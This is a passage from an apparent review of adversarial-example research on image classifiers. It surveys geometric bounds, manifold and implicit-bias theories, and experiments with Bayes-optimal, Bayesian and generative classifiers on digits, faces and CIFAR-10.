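Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested these ideas on a problem simple enough to analyse completely. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to classify each point by its sphere. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 20 million more and saw no errors. They then ran an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so the correct answer could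 not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier of these spheres. If it gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

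Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this comes to about 0.10. To raise it to 0.41, the error rate would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three very different designs, and those with measurable error rates came close to the limit. On this problem, then, the networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

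The limit does not explain why errors occur at all. One of the three designs squares its hidden values, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of the 500 directions. The network classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was 10⁻²⁰ because the errors in the coefficients nearly always averaged out. With an unlimited supply of fresh points, the same network learned a perfect boundary, with no adversarial examples.

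A different method can work with far less data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) links two points if the distance between them is below a threshold slightly above √2. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about √2 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.3 times as far apart. The links therefore identify the points on the inner sphere, and the resulting classifier makes almost no errors even under attack. High dimension makes even a small error rate very harmful on this problem, but it does not force a classifier to make errors.

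### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Shafahi and colleagues proved a more general result for images whose values lie between 0 and 1. Pick a random image from a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images. With a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

the classifier either gets that image wrong or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε. Here U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, compared with spreading it evenly over all possible images. The theorem also assumes that the classifier must give every input a label, with no option to answer "don't know".

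If the class is static, with every colour value equally likely, then U is 1, and at ε = 0.5 the theorem guarantees that at least 93% of images are misclassified or have an adversarial example. But real classes are far more concentrated than static, and U grows very quickly with concentration. If each of the 3,072 colour values can take only half of its range, U is 2^3072, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18.4, which is enough to change every colour value by 85 steps out of 255. For ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, this form of the bound guarantees nothing even for static.

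Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that U can be infinite if images lie on a thin surface, and they suggest adding a little noise to every pixel to give the surface some thickness. This makes U finite, but not necessarily small. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested the effects of dimension and image complexity separately. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness does not change if the ℓ2 budget grows in step with the image. Ordinary networks nevertheless became much more fragile on the larger digits, which they attribute to the training process. They then compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, which have 3,136 values per image, with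 CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Networks were far more fragile on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U.

A theorem that applies to every classifier also applies to people. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) accordingly applies similar bounds to human vision. But if the bounds hold equally for people and networks, they cannot explain why a perturbation fools the network and not the person. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry and doubts that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself.

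### On and off the manifold

Nearly all possible pixel grids look like static, and the few that are photographs share a lot of structure. Many researchers picture photographs as lying on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes much of the vulnerability to adversarial examples to the codimension, which is the number of dimensions in the space minus the number in the surface. A network learns from training how to label points on the surface, and each extra dimension gives an attacker another direction in which to move an input off it. In synthetic experiments, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) found that robustness fell steadily as the codimension rose. Sampling the surface much more densely did not notably help.

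Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a more specific picture, in which photographs are points on a horizontal sheet, some showing cats and others guacamole. They argue that training pulls the decision boundary close to the whole sheet, rather than standing it like a wall between the two groups, and then presses shallow dimples into it so that it passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole. A cat is then a tiny vertical step from the guacamole side of the boundary, even though the nearest picture of guacamole is far away across the sheet. That vertical step is spread thinly over thousands of pixels, so it looks like noise rather than guacamole.

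To test this, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and used its outputs to approximate the sheet. They split adversarial perturbations into a part along the sheet and a part at right angles to it. In their examples, the part at right angles was nearly enough by itself to change the network's answer. The part along the sheet barely affected the network, but it changed the images in ways that made visual sense, such as starting to open the loops of an 8 to form a 2, or turning the ground under a plane blue like the sea.

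The split depends on the autoencoder, which is a problem for the test. As Shamir and colleagues say, compression mainly discards fine detail. If real photographs contain fine patterns that help predict the label, the autoencoder may drop them, and the test will count them as off the sheet. Shamir and colleagues associate the off-sheet directions with non-robust features and regard the two accounts as complementary.

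In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) avoided this problem by using a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. For nearly every ordinary adversarial example, the closest valid letter was the original image, so the perturbation left the manifold almost at right angles.

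But Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold, by changing an image's shift, shear, scale and rotation instead of its pixels. These were harder to find, and they behaved like ordinary mistakes in that test error and the success rate of attacks on the manifold both fell as the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000. The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed, except for networks with adversarial training.

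Stutz and colleagues' result limits what we can infer from the concentric spheres. Gilmer and colleagues' attack stayed on the data's surface, where reducing the error rate does improve robustness. But in Stutz and colleagues' experiment on letters, reducing the error rate had almost no effect on ordinary adversarial examples, which aren't confined to the data's surface.

### Do real images leave room for a robust classifier?

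Geometry could still make every classifier fragile if images from different classes were close together. Suppose a cat image and a dog image are so similar that an attacker can turn both into the same image within the budget. Any classifier must then get at least one of the two wrong under attack. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) uses such pairs to calculate a minimum error rate under attack. For example, if 100 cats and 100 dogs contain 10 separate pairs, every classifier will get at least 10 of the 200 images wrong, or 5%. Optimal transport finds the pairing that gives the highest minimum. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends these bounds and stresses that they apply even to classifiers with no ordinary test error, unlike bounds that derive adversarial examples from existing mistakes.

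Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between classes in four image datasets. They call a dataset r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. In all four datasets, r was much larger than the usual perturbation budgets. Perturbations within those budgets therefore can't turn two images from different classes into the same image, so the pairing argument gives a minimum error of zero on these datasets.

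If the classes are r-separated, a classifier that gives each input the label of the closest class is robust. An image that moves by less than r is still within r of its own class. It started at least 2r from every other class, so it is still more than r away from them, and its label does not change. Neural networks can represent such robust solutions. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) constructs a network whose units compute distances, with provably perfect robustness on any r-separated dataset.

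This is limited evidence, because the rule of choosing the closest class requires knowing every image that can occur, including the test images. The classes in a finite dataset can also be well separated even if some cat and dog photographs outside it are closer together. Still, the measurements make it hard to argue that the usual perturbation budgets rule out robust classifiers on these datasets.

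Gilmer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about handwritten digits. They made a hypothetical set of errors by cutting off the 1% of digits at one end of the direction in which digits vary most. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Errors on these digits can therefore be about five times as far away as they were for that network. A set cut off along a direction of low variance contained just 0.01% of the digits but was only 0.084 away on average, as we would expect from boundary tilting.

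Recent work has shifted to the geometry that training produces, rather than the geometry of the data. One example is Salvatore and colleagues' 2026 measurements of what networks accept as a "cat". In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) train a network one layer at a time, controlling the ratio between the distances separating images of different classes and those within the same class. On handwritten digits and small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, these networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on clean images and more robust to attack, especially in their deeper layers.

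This suggests that networks trained on the same data can be more or less fragile depending on how they are trained. But the main experiments by Ren and colleagues use only the fast gradient sign method and random noise. The outputs of their network's units flatten out for large inputs, which could leave a single-step attack with little gradient to follow. A multi-step attack would be a much better test.

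If robust classifiers exist for these images, something else must explain why training doesn't find them. A shortage of data may partly explain it. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that even when a robust linear classifier exists, the number of examples needed to learn one can grow in proportion to the dimension, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy stays the same. Gradient descent may also favor solutions that aren't robust. When Gilmer and colleagues started their ellipsoid network from a perfect solution, adversarial examples reappeared after 1,000 training steps, because training lowered the average loss but made the worst case worse.

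Transfer is harder to explain geometrically. Shamir and colleagues list it as their main open problem and hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will help to solve it. But a shared manifold only means that different networks have the same directions leading off it. For a perturbation to transfer, the networks must also agree on which label each direction leads to.

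## Proofs about limited data and gradient descent

Researchers have proved that too little data and the bias of a training rule can each keep a learner from finding a robust solution. The proofs use simple settings, in some of which the model can represent the correct solution.

### Too few examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues study two round clouds of points, one for each class. An input with label y, which is +1 or −1, is

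x = yθ* + noise

Here θ* is the centre of the positive class. It has length √d, where d is the number of input values, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The standard deviation σ of the noise in each coordinate can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), which can be much larger than 1, so a classifier has to combine weak evidence from many coordinates.

The simplest learner takes a single example and uses w = yx as its weights. Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every coordinate of θ* is +1 or −1. For a new input, the evidence for the correct class, y(w · x), averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier gets far fewer than one input in 1,000 wrong. But its weights contain noise from the training example as well as the signal. An attacker who may change each coordinate of the input by 0.25 can use all the weights, including their noise, to lower the evidence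 by about 10,200, and the classifier then fails about half the time. If the weights were exactly θ*, an attacker with the same limit could lower the evidence by only 2,500.

Averaging several examples reduces the noise. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for robustness. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an error rate of nearly one half under attack. The theorem describes how the gap between the data needed for ordinary accuracy and for robustness grows with dimension. That gap can be small in practice, since four examples would cut the error rate under attack to about 0.03% in the case above. The proof uses only one perturbation per class, chosen without reference to the classifier, so it also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers.

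The gap depends on the type of data. If every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1, linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any small perturbation, so a few examples are enough again. Images of handwritten digits are almost black and white, and adding a thresholding step to an ordinary network made it nearly as robust at ε = 0.1 as the best defences of the time.

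This shortcut doesn't work for photographs. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network learned to resist attacks on its training images but did so on only 47% of test images, although it classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly. The gap suggests a shortage of data, and later trials did gain robustness from extra images. But a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary networks are easy to fool even on their own training images. The one-example classifier is very robust on the example it learned from, since its weights match that example's noise.

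### A well-specified model that fails under attack

Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai (2021), in *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model*, constructed a model that remains vulnerable to adversarial examples however much data it gets. The input is a single number x between −1 and 1, and the correct label is always +1. The model is a weighted sum of a constant and many sine and cosine waves, with far more of these features than evenly spaced training points. The constant alone gives the right answer everywhere, so the model is well-specified. The labels contain no noise, and the attacker can change only x.

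Some of the waves match the constant at every training point. A cosine that completes a whole number of cycles between neighbouring points can equal 1 at all of them. Engineers call such waves aliases of the constant. Among the solutions that fit the labels, the training rule picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, where the constant's weight counts less than the others. This rule favours spreading the weight over many features. One feature needs a weight of 1 to produce an output of 1, while 100 features can do so with weights of 0.01 each, which lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 0.01. Unless the constant's weight counts much less than the others, the constant ends up with a small share of the total weight.

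At the training points, the aliases all peak together and the output is 1. Elsewhere they mostly cancel, and the small constant keeps the output just above zero, which still gives the right label. But right beside each training point, the aliases add up to a negative value. If the constant's share of the output is below about a sixth, the output there drops below zero and the model gives the wrong label.

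Narang and colleagues prove that, for a range of discounts, as the number of training points n grows, the share of inputs the model gets wrong tends to 0 while the share within 2/n of an error tends to 1. Any fixed perturbation budget eventually exceeds 2/n, so an attacker can then fool the model on almost every input. More data does not help because the number of waves grows faster than n. In experiments with randomly placed training points and a budget of 1/n, the error rate under attack approached 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

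This is a direct objection to the misspecification explanation, because one setting of the parameters matches the truth perfectly, but the training rule leads to a fragile one instead.

A defender of the latent-variable account can still reply that the variable is unidentified. The constant and its aliases have the same values at every training point but differ right next to those points, much as the weights (1, 0) and (−9, 10) give the same output whenever the two inputs are equal. Narang and colleagues themselves connect their result to under-specification, where several solutions fit the data.

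This reply concedes a good deal, though, because the ambiguity here comes from having too few points for the size of the model. Labels for every x between −1 and 1 would rule out the aliases, whereas no amount of similar data would determine the weights in the two-input case. The account also still needs a claim about optimization to explain why training produces the aliases rather than the constant.

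### Why a better margin can mean less robustness

Ordinary network training has no explicit rule in favour of small weights, but gradient descent can behave as though it had one. Researchers call this kind of tendency an implicit bias. The theorems mostly concern networks with two layers:

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Each term is one neuron, which is active only when wⱼ · x + bⱼ is positive. The sign of N(x) gives the class. The theorems also replace gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit as the steps become infinitely small.

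Lyu and Li, and also Ji and Telgarsky, showed where gradient flow takes such a network under two common losses, the logistic and the exponential. Once the loss is low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly, the weights grow without limit but their proportions settle. These proportions match a stationary point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

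where θ contains all the weights and biases. At a stationary point, no tiny adjustment of θ improves matters to first order, although a better solution may exist elsewhere.

For a linear classifier without a bias, solving this problem also maximises the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, which is at least 1/‖w‖. This is not guaranteed for a two-layer network, because the size of the parameters no longer determines how quickly the output changes with the input.

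*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates this with two networks that fit the same data. Suppose the inputs have d = 10,000 coordinates and there is one training example per coordinate. Each example is 100 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere, and half of the examples are labeled positive. One network has a neuron for each example, with a weight of 0.02 on that example's coordinate and a bias of −1. The neuron's output for its own example is 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1. For any other example, its weighted input plus bias is −1, so it is inactive.

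The other network halves the weights to 0.01 and removes the biases. Its outputs on the training examples are the same and its parameters are smaller, so it does better on the margin problem. But without biases, the neurons that a training example doesn't activate are exactly at their threshold. If an attacker takes a positive example and raises the 5,000 coordinates of the negative examples by 0.04 each, the neuron for each negative example contributes −0.0004. Together they contribute −2, and the output falls from 1 to −1. This perturbation has a length of 2.8, whereas the network with biases withstands any perturbation shorter than 50.

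Vardi and colleagues prove a general version for training inputs that have length √d and are nearly orthogonal to one another. For such inputs, there is a network that can be fooled only by a perturbation of order √d. But at every stationary point of the margin problem, a single perturbation of order √(d/m) changes the network's classification of all m training examples when it is added to the inputs in one class and subtracted from those in the other. This holds for any network width, provided that neither class is too rare.

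The theorem applies only to training examples, and only when there are no more of them than input dimensions. In experiments with up to about 32,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, a single small perturbation still flipped at least 92% of them. But these examples had random labels, so the networks had no concept to learn.

### Why one perturbation fools many networks

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs. The data form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The class "pet", for example, might include separate clusters of cats and rabbits. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles. Inputs scatter around them with a standard deviation of at most 1 per coordinate.

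A robust network for these data has one neuron per cluster, with a bias that keeps the neuron inactive on the other clusters. Only a perturbation longer than √d/8 can fool this network. Gradient flow also leads to a network that classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) fools it on nearly all of them, again at any width. As before, this result assumes that a reasonable share of the clusters belongs to each class.

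The perturbation is the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones, scaled down. A linear classifier whose weights are this same difference, divided by d, illustrates why the perturbation can be so short. If the centres are exactly at right angles, the classifier's output at each centre is +1 or −1, because the other centres contribute nothing. But movement in any of the k directions changes the output, so an attacker can combine small movements in all of them. With d = 10,000 and k = 25, a perturbation of length 20 brings the output to zero, although the centres have length 100. Frei and colleagues show that the trained networks have the same weakness despite being nonlinear. In the robust network, only one neuron is active near a typical input, so only movement in one direction affects the output.

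The perturbation is universal because it depends on the input only through its class. It is determined by the cluster centres and not by the network, so it transfers to every two-layer network that gradient flow could reach from these data. The geometric accounts could not explain why different networks assign the same label to the same direction. In this setting, they do so because they all combine the same centres.

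### Changing the bias

In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) treated the cluster as a latent variable, since the labels give an input's class but not its cluster. They conjectured that a ReLU network with small initial weights learns only the average of each class's cluster centres. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this for a closely related setting in *Feature Averaging*.

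Min and Vidal proposed changing each neuron's activation from max(0, w · x) to

max(0, w · x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. A higher p reduces the neuron's response to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. This matters early in training, when the weights are still small and mainly change direction.

Suppose a neuron's direction has coordinates 0.8 and 0.6 along two centres of its class. With p = 1, both centres pull on it equally, so it turns towards their average. With p = 2, the pulls are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, which matches its current direction, so it does not turn. With p = 3, the ratio is 0.64 to 0.36, which is more lopsided, so it turns towards the closer centre. Neurons therefore tend to specialise in single clusters only when p is above 2.

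If we rescale the data so that the centres have length 1, a network that learns class averages fails at a perturbation of about 1/√k, or 0.22 for 20 clusters. A network that learns the individual centres can withstand almost √2/2, or 0.71. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves that no classifier can withstand a larger perturbation without losing accuracy, and that the Bayes-optimal classifier nearly reaches this limit. It also proves that for p above 2 and tight clusters, gradient flow finds a network that nearly reaches the limit without adversarial training. The proof uses a squared-error loss and requires initial weights that point clearly towards particular centres. Random initial weights do not meet this requirement, though they worked in experiments.

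More detailed labels can have the same effect. Li and colleagues prove that if the labels identify the cluster, gradient descent on an ordinary ReLU network learns each centre separately, and the resulting two-class classifier is about as robust as possible. This seems to support the claim about unidentified variables, because labelling the latent variable removes the fragility. But robustness still depends on which solution gradient descent finds, since Li and colleagues also construct a network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly and is fragile.

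Two papers from 2026 extend the theory to other models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* studies models that learn a task from examples in their input. For one simplified version, it shows that gradient flow on the last layer under an adversarial loss converges to the best possible robust classifier from any starting point. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues look for approximate clusters in the internal representations of pretrained networks and use them to guarantee robustness.

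### How far the proofs reach

These results show that adversarial examples can arise without misspecification, and even when robust solutions exist. They are much weaker evidence about why image classifiers are fragile, because the proofs assume data very unlike photographs.

Frei and colleagues make especially demanding assumptions. With ten clusters at right angles and a standard deviation of 1, they require about 50 million input dimensions. Even if each cluster shrinks almost to a point, they allow only about 300 clusters in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Ignoring constant factors, the perturbation would then be about 6% of the input's length, whereas the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is less than 2% of the length of a mid-grey photograph. Li and colleagues assume that the number of dimensions is at least on the order of k¹⁰ for k clusters, which is ten billion for ten clusters.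 The effect does not require that many dimensions, since they also observed it in a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

The cluster theorems also leave some basic facts unexplained. Their perturbation is a blend of cluster centres, which for images would look more like many faint overlaid pictures than like static. Because networks can be robust without losing accuracy in these settings, the theorems do not explain why adversarial training makes networks less accurate on clean photographs.

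Tests on real images give the theory partial support. When Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones, a higher p made the networks more robust and slightly more accurate. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the proof's mechanism cannot fully explain the improvement. Li and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two and found that networks trained on the original ten labels resisted attack better than networks trained on the merged ones. But ordinary ten-class networks are still extremely fragile, and so was AlexNet, which was trained on 1,000 classes. If missing labels are the main problem, these networks need far finer labels than any standard dataset provides.

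## Experiments with classifiers that model how the data arise

If networks are fragile because they have the wrong latent variables, a classifier with the right ones should resist attack. This is hard to test on photographs because nobody knows the process that produces them. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) therefore generated realistic images from a process they had chosen.

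### Faces from a known process

Richardson and Weiss began with 12 ways of splitting celebrity photographs into two classes, such as smiling and not smiling, and with three pairs of handwritten digits. They fitted each class with a mixture of factor analysers, which approximates a curved surface with many flat patches. The model produces an image by picking a patch and a random point on it, then adding a little noise to every pixel. The latent variables are the patch and the position on it, which has only ten coordinates for faces.

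They then drew new training and test images from the fitted models. These images look like slightly blurry faces and digits. When tested on real photographs, networks trained on the artificial faces were only about five percentage points less accurate than networks trained on real faces. Because the models give the exact probability of any image, it is easy to compute the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the class that makes the image more likely. This classifier was close to 100% accurate on every dataset.

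The optimal classifier's robustness depends on whether the classes are symmetric. In the symmetric datasets, every patch has the same small amount of noise around it. If the patches also have the same spread and the noise is tiny, the optimal rule is to choose the class with the closest patch. As with r-separated classes, an attacker then needs a perturbation at least half as long as the gap between patches of different classes, regardless of the number of pixels. For male and female faces, the closest patch of the other class was 6.2 away on average, and the average successful attack had an ℓ2 length of 3.3.

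Asymmetry between classes can make even the optimal classifier fragile. Suppose two classes differ only in how much they vary along one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in class A and 1 in class B. An image at their shared average is 100 times as likely under A. But if it moves just over 0.03 in that direction, it becomes more likely under B, because that distance is about three standard deviations for A and only 0.03 for B. Richardson and Weiss created this kind of asymmetry by giving each class one extra component with much more noise. The average size of an attack on the optimal classifier for male and female faces then fell from 3.3 to 0.9.

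The asymmetric datasets are a problem for the simplest form of the latent-variable account, because a classifier with exactly the right latent structure can still be fragile on them. The classifier relies on a difference in noise that people don't use to tell men from women, which is no more a statistical error than relying on the invisible ripple in cats' fur.

### What ordinary training found

Richardson and Weiss next trained other classifiers on the symmetric datasets, where a robust and accurate solution certainly exists. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations that changed each classifier's answer. On the faces, perturbations shorter than about 1.5 were almost invisible, while those around 3 visibly changed the picture.

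| Dataset | Bayes-optimal | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The convolutional network was accurate but more fragile than the optimal classifier on all 15 datasets, though the gap was smaller for digits. Making the network wider or deeper did not help, and neither did training it on more images, up to a million. Adversarial training produced a robust network at only one of the settings tested, and that network was much less accurate than the optimal classifier. This loss of accuracy cannot come from a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the data, because the optimal classifier has both.

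A support vector machine (SVM) looks for a boundary that leaves a wide margin between the classes. The linear version was the most fragile of the four classifiers. The version with a radial basis function (RBF) gives an image x the score

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

where the xᵢ are training images, yᵢ is +1 or −1, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. Each training image votes for its own class, and its vote fades with distance at a rate set by γ. This classifier was robust on all 15 datasets, although its accuracy on the faces ranged from 86% to 100%, against at least 98% for the convolutional network.

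The same pattern appeared on real photographs. With pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, it took larger perturbations to fool the RBF SVM than the convolutional network, but the SVM was 7% less accurate on average. Richardson and Weiss searched only briefly for good settings, so other settings might give the SVM a better balance of robustness and accuracy. Unlike with the symmetric datasets, some of the trade-off could also come from asymmetries between the classes.

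### Bad training or the wrong latent variables?

Richardson and Weiss attribute the fragility to suboptimal training. A robust classifier exists for the symmetric data, and the RBF SVM learned one from the same images on which the convolutional network was trained and remained fragile. This fits the theorems in which gradient descent is biased toward fragile solutions, and it rules out a simple shortage of data as the cause.

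A defender of the latent-variable account can instead argue that the convolutional network is fragile because it has not learned the variables that produced the images. The optimal classifier contains the true mixture, including the patches, the positions on them and the noise, but the network has no such structure built in.

The RBF SVM's results are a serious problem for that reading. The SVM uses only distances to training images and does not represent patches or a face's coordinates. Yet on "Smiling" its average attack size was 71% of the optimal classifier's and 2.6 times the convolutional network's. So a classifier can be fairly robust on these datasets without the true latent structure.

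The defender could fairly describe the SVM as a crude model of how the data arise. If all the αᵢ are equal, its score compares estimates of each class's density around x, each built by placing a small bump on every training image of that class. But this description gives up most of the original claim, because the bumps record where smiling faces lie among all possible images and contain nothing about mouths. The SVM is like the optimal classifier in that its answer depends on distances to each class, which a small perturbation can barely change.

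The claim about unidentified variables holds up better. Richardson and Weiss say that all the adversarial examples in their setting lie off the manifold, where the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01 in each direction. A step of 0.86 in one of these directions is 86 standard deviations, so even a million training images would include nothing like it. The images therefore don't determine how a network should respond to such a step. The SVM's distance rule leads to a sensible response, unlike the convolutional network's training.

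### Bayesian networks that can doubt

A learner could also lower its confidence when the data do not settle the answer. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting, and it averages the predictions of all the networks that fit the data. In the two-input case, it would keep both weight settings, (1, 0) and (−9, 10), and their disagreement on unequal inputs would indicate that the answer there is uncertain.

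Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that this kind of network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions:

- Its architecture builds in every transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged. For the two concentric spheres, this means rotation, and one training point from each sphere is then enough to cover all the data.
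- Its uncertainty rises quickly enough away from the training data and their transformed versions.

The proof assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly. Because its output is continuous, each training point has a small ball around it in which the network stays confident and correct. The second condition implies that the network is uncertain everywhere outside these balls, so it is never confidently wrong.

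This is a weaker guarantee than robust accuracy, because Gal and Smith count an input as adversarial only if the network is confident in its wrong answer. An attacker could make the network unsure about every image without contradicting the theorem. The balls can also be extremely small, so the theorem guarantees nothing at a particular budget such as 8/255. Gal and Smith say that theirs is not an existence proof. They also note that idealised RBF networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers with a "don't know" option can satisfy the conditions. The theorem requires a model to detect how far an input is from the data, which it can do without modelling the process that produced the data.

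To test the idea, Gal and Smith generated images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 from a model with two latent variables, so they could calculate how likely each image was. They sampled the network's weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that many researchers regard as the gold standard. The network's uncertainty closely followed the true density of the images. A multi-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed 14% of the HMC network's answers and 52% of an ordinary network's. Random noise with the same limit changed 10% of the HMC network's answers. With a faster approximation that uses dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), the network was wrongly confident in "holes" far from the data.

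Later attacks on real Bayesian networks were far more successful. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) attacked the average prediction of several sampled networks at each of 40 PGD steps. An HMC network's accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 99.3% to 0.57% at ε = 0.3, slightly below an ordinary network's 1.1%. On CIFAR-10, where HMC takes too much compute, three approximate methods had 4% to 5% accuracy at ε = 8/255, about the same as an ordinary network.

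Feng and colleagues also found that programming errors explained several earlier reports of robustness. In one case, the code twice applied the function that turns scores into probabilities, which made many gradients vanish. The measured accuracy of an HMC network under attack fell from 97% to 2.2% once they fixed the evaluation. They found similar errors in a study by Smith and Gal that used dropout to detect adversarial pictures of cats and dogs.

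The theorem concerns confident errors by an ideal network, so none of this refutes it, and the most relevant test is whether uncertainty can identify the attacked images. Feng and colleagues mixed clean and attacked digits in equal numbers, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the rest. Random rejection would score about 50%, and a perfect detector would score 87.5%. Against an attack that also lowered the network's uncertainty, HMC scored 60%, while the approximate methods scored between 18% and 27%. On a harder dataset of clothing images, HMC fell to 41%. Better Bayesian inference seems to help with detection, but even the best available falls far short of the ideal.

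### Generative classifiers on digits and photographs

A generative classifier makes direct use of a model of each class. It applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

An ordinary network directly estimates p(y | x), the probability that image x belongs to class y. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability that class y would produce image x, and picks the class for which this probability is highest.

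Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built such a classifier for handwritten digits. For each digit, they trained a separate variational autoencoder, a model that learns to produce images from a few latent variables. To classify an image, the program searches each autoencoder for the latent values that best reproduce it, trying 8,000 random settings and then improving the best one with 50 gradient steps. A digit scores well if its autoencoder can reproduce the image closely using fairly typical latent values.

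An attacker cannot easily exploit this comparison, because a perturbation of length ε changes the distance between the image and any reconstruction by at most ε. Schott and colleagues used this fact to calculate an average guaranteed robustness of 0.69 in ℓ2 distance, assuming that the search finds the best reconstruction.

The median successful attack on the generative classifier used a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 2.3, compared with 1.1 for an ordinary network and 1.4 for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. When perturbations were limited to a length of 1.5, the three models' accuracies were 80%, 8% and 35%, respectively. Many of the successful perturbations to the generative classifier's inputs made the digit look partly like another digit, as we would expect if the model had learned something close to the intended concepts.

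The results under ℓ∞ attack were less impressive. At ε = 0.3, the generative classifier scored only 8%, against 88% for adversarial training. A version that first turned every pixel black or white scored 77%, but most of that gain came from the added step, since an ordinary network with the same step reached 64%.

Schott and colleagues tested their classifier with an unusually wide range of attacks, including some that use only the model's final answer, some carried over from other networks, and one designed for this model. The search for latent values makes exact gradients unavailable, so the gradient-based attacks estimated them numerically. A stronger attack might do better.

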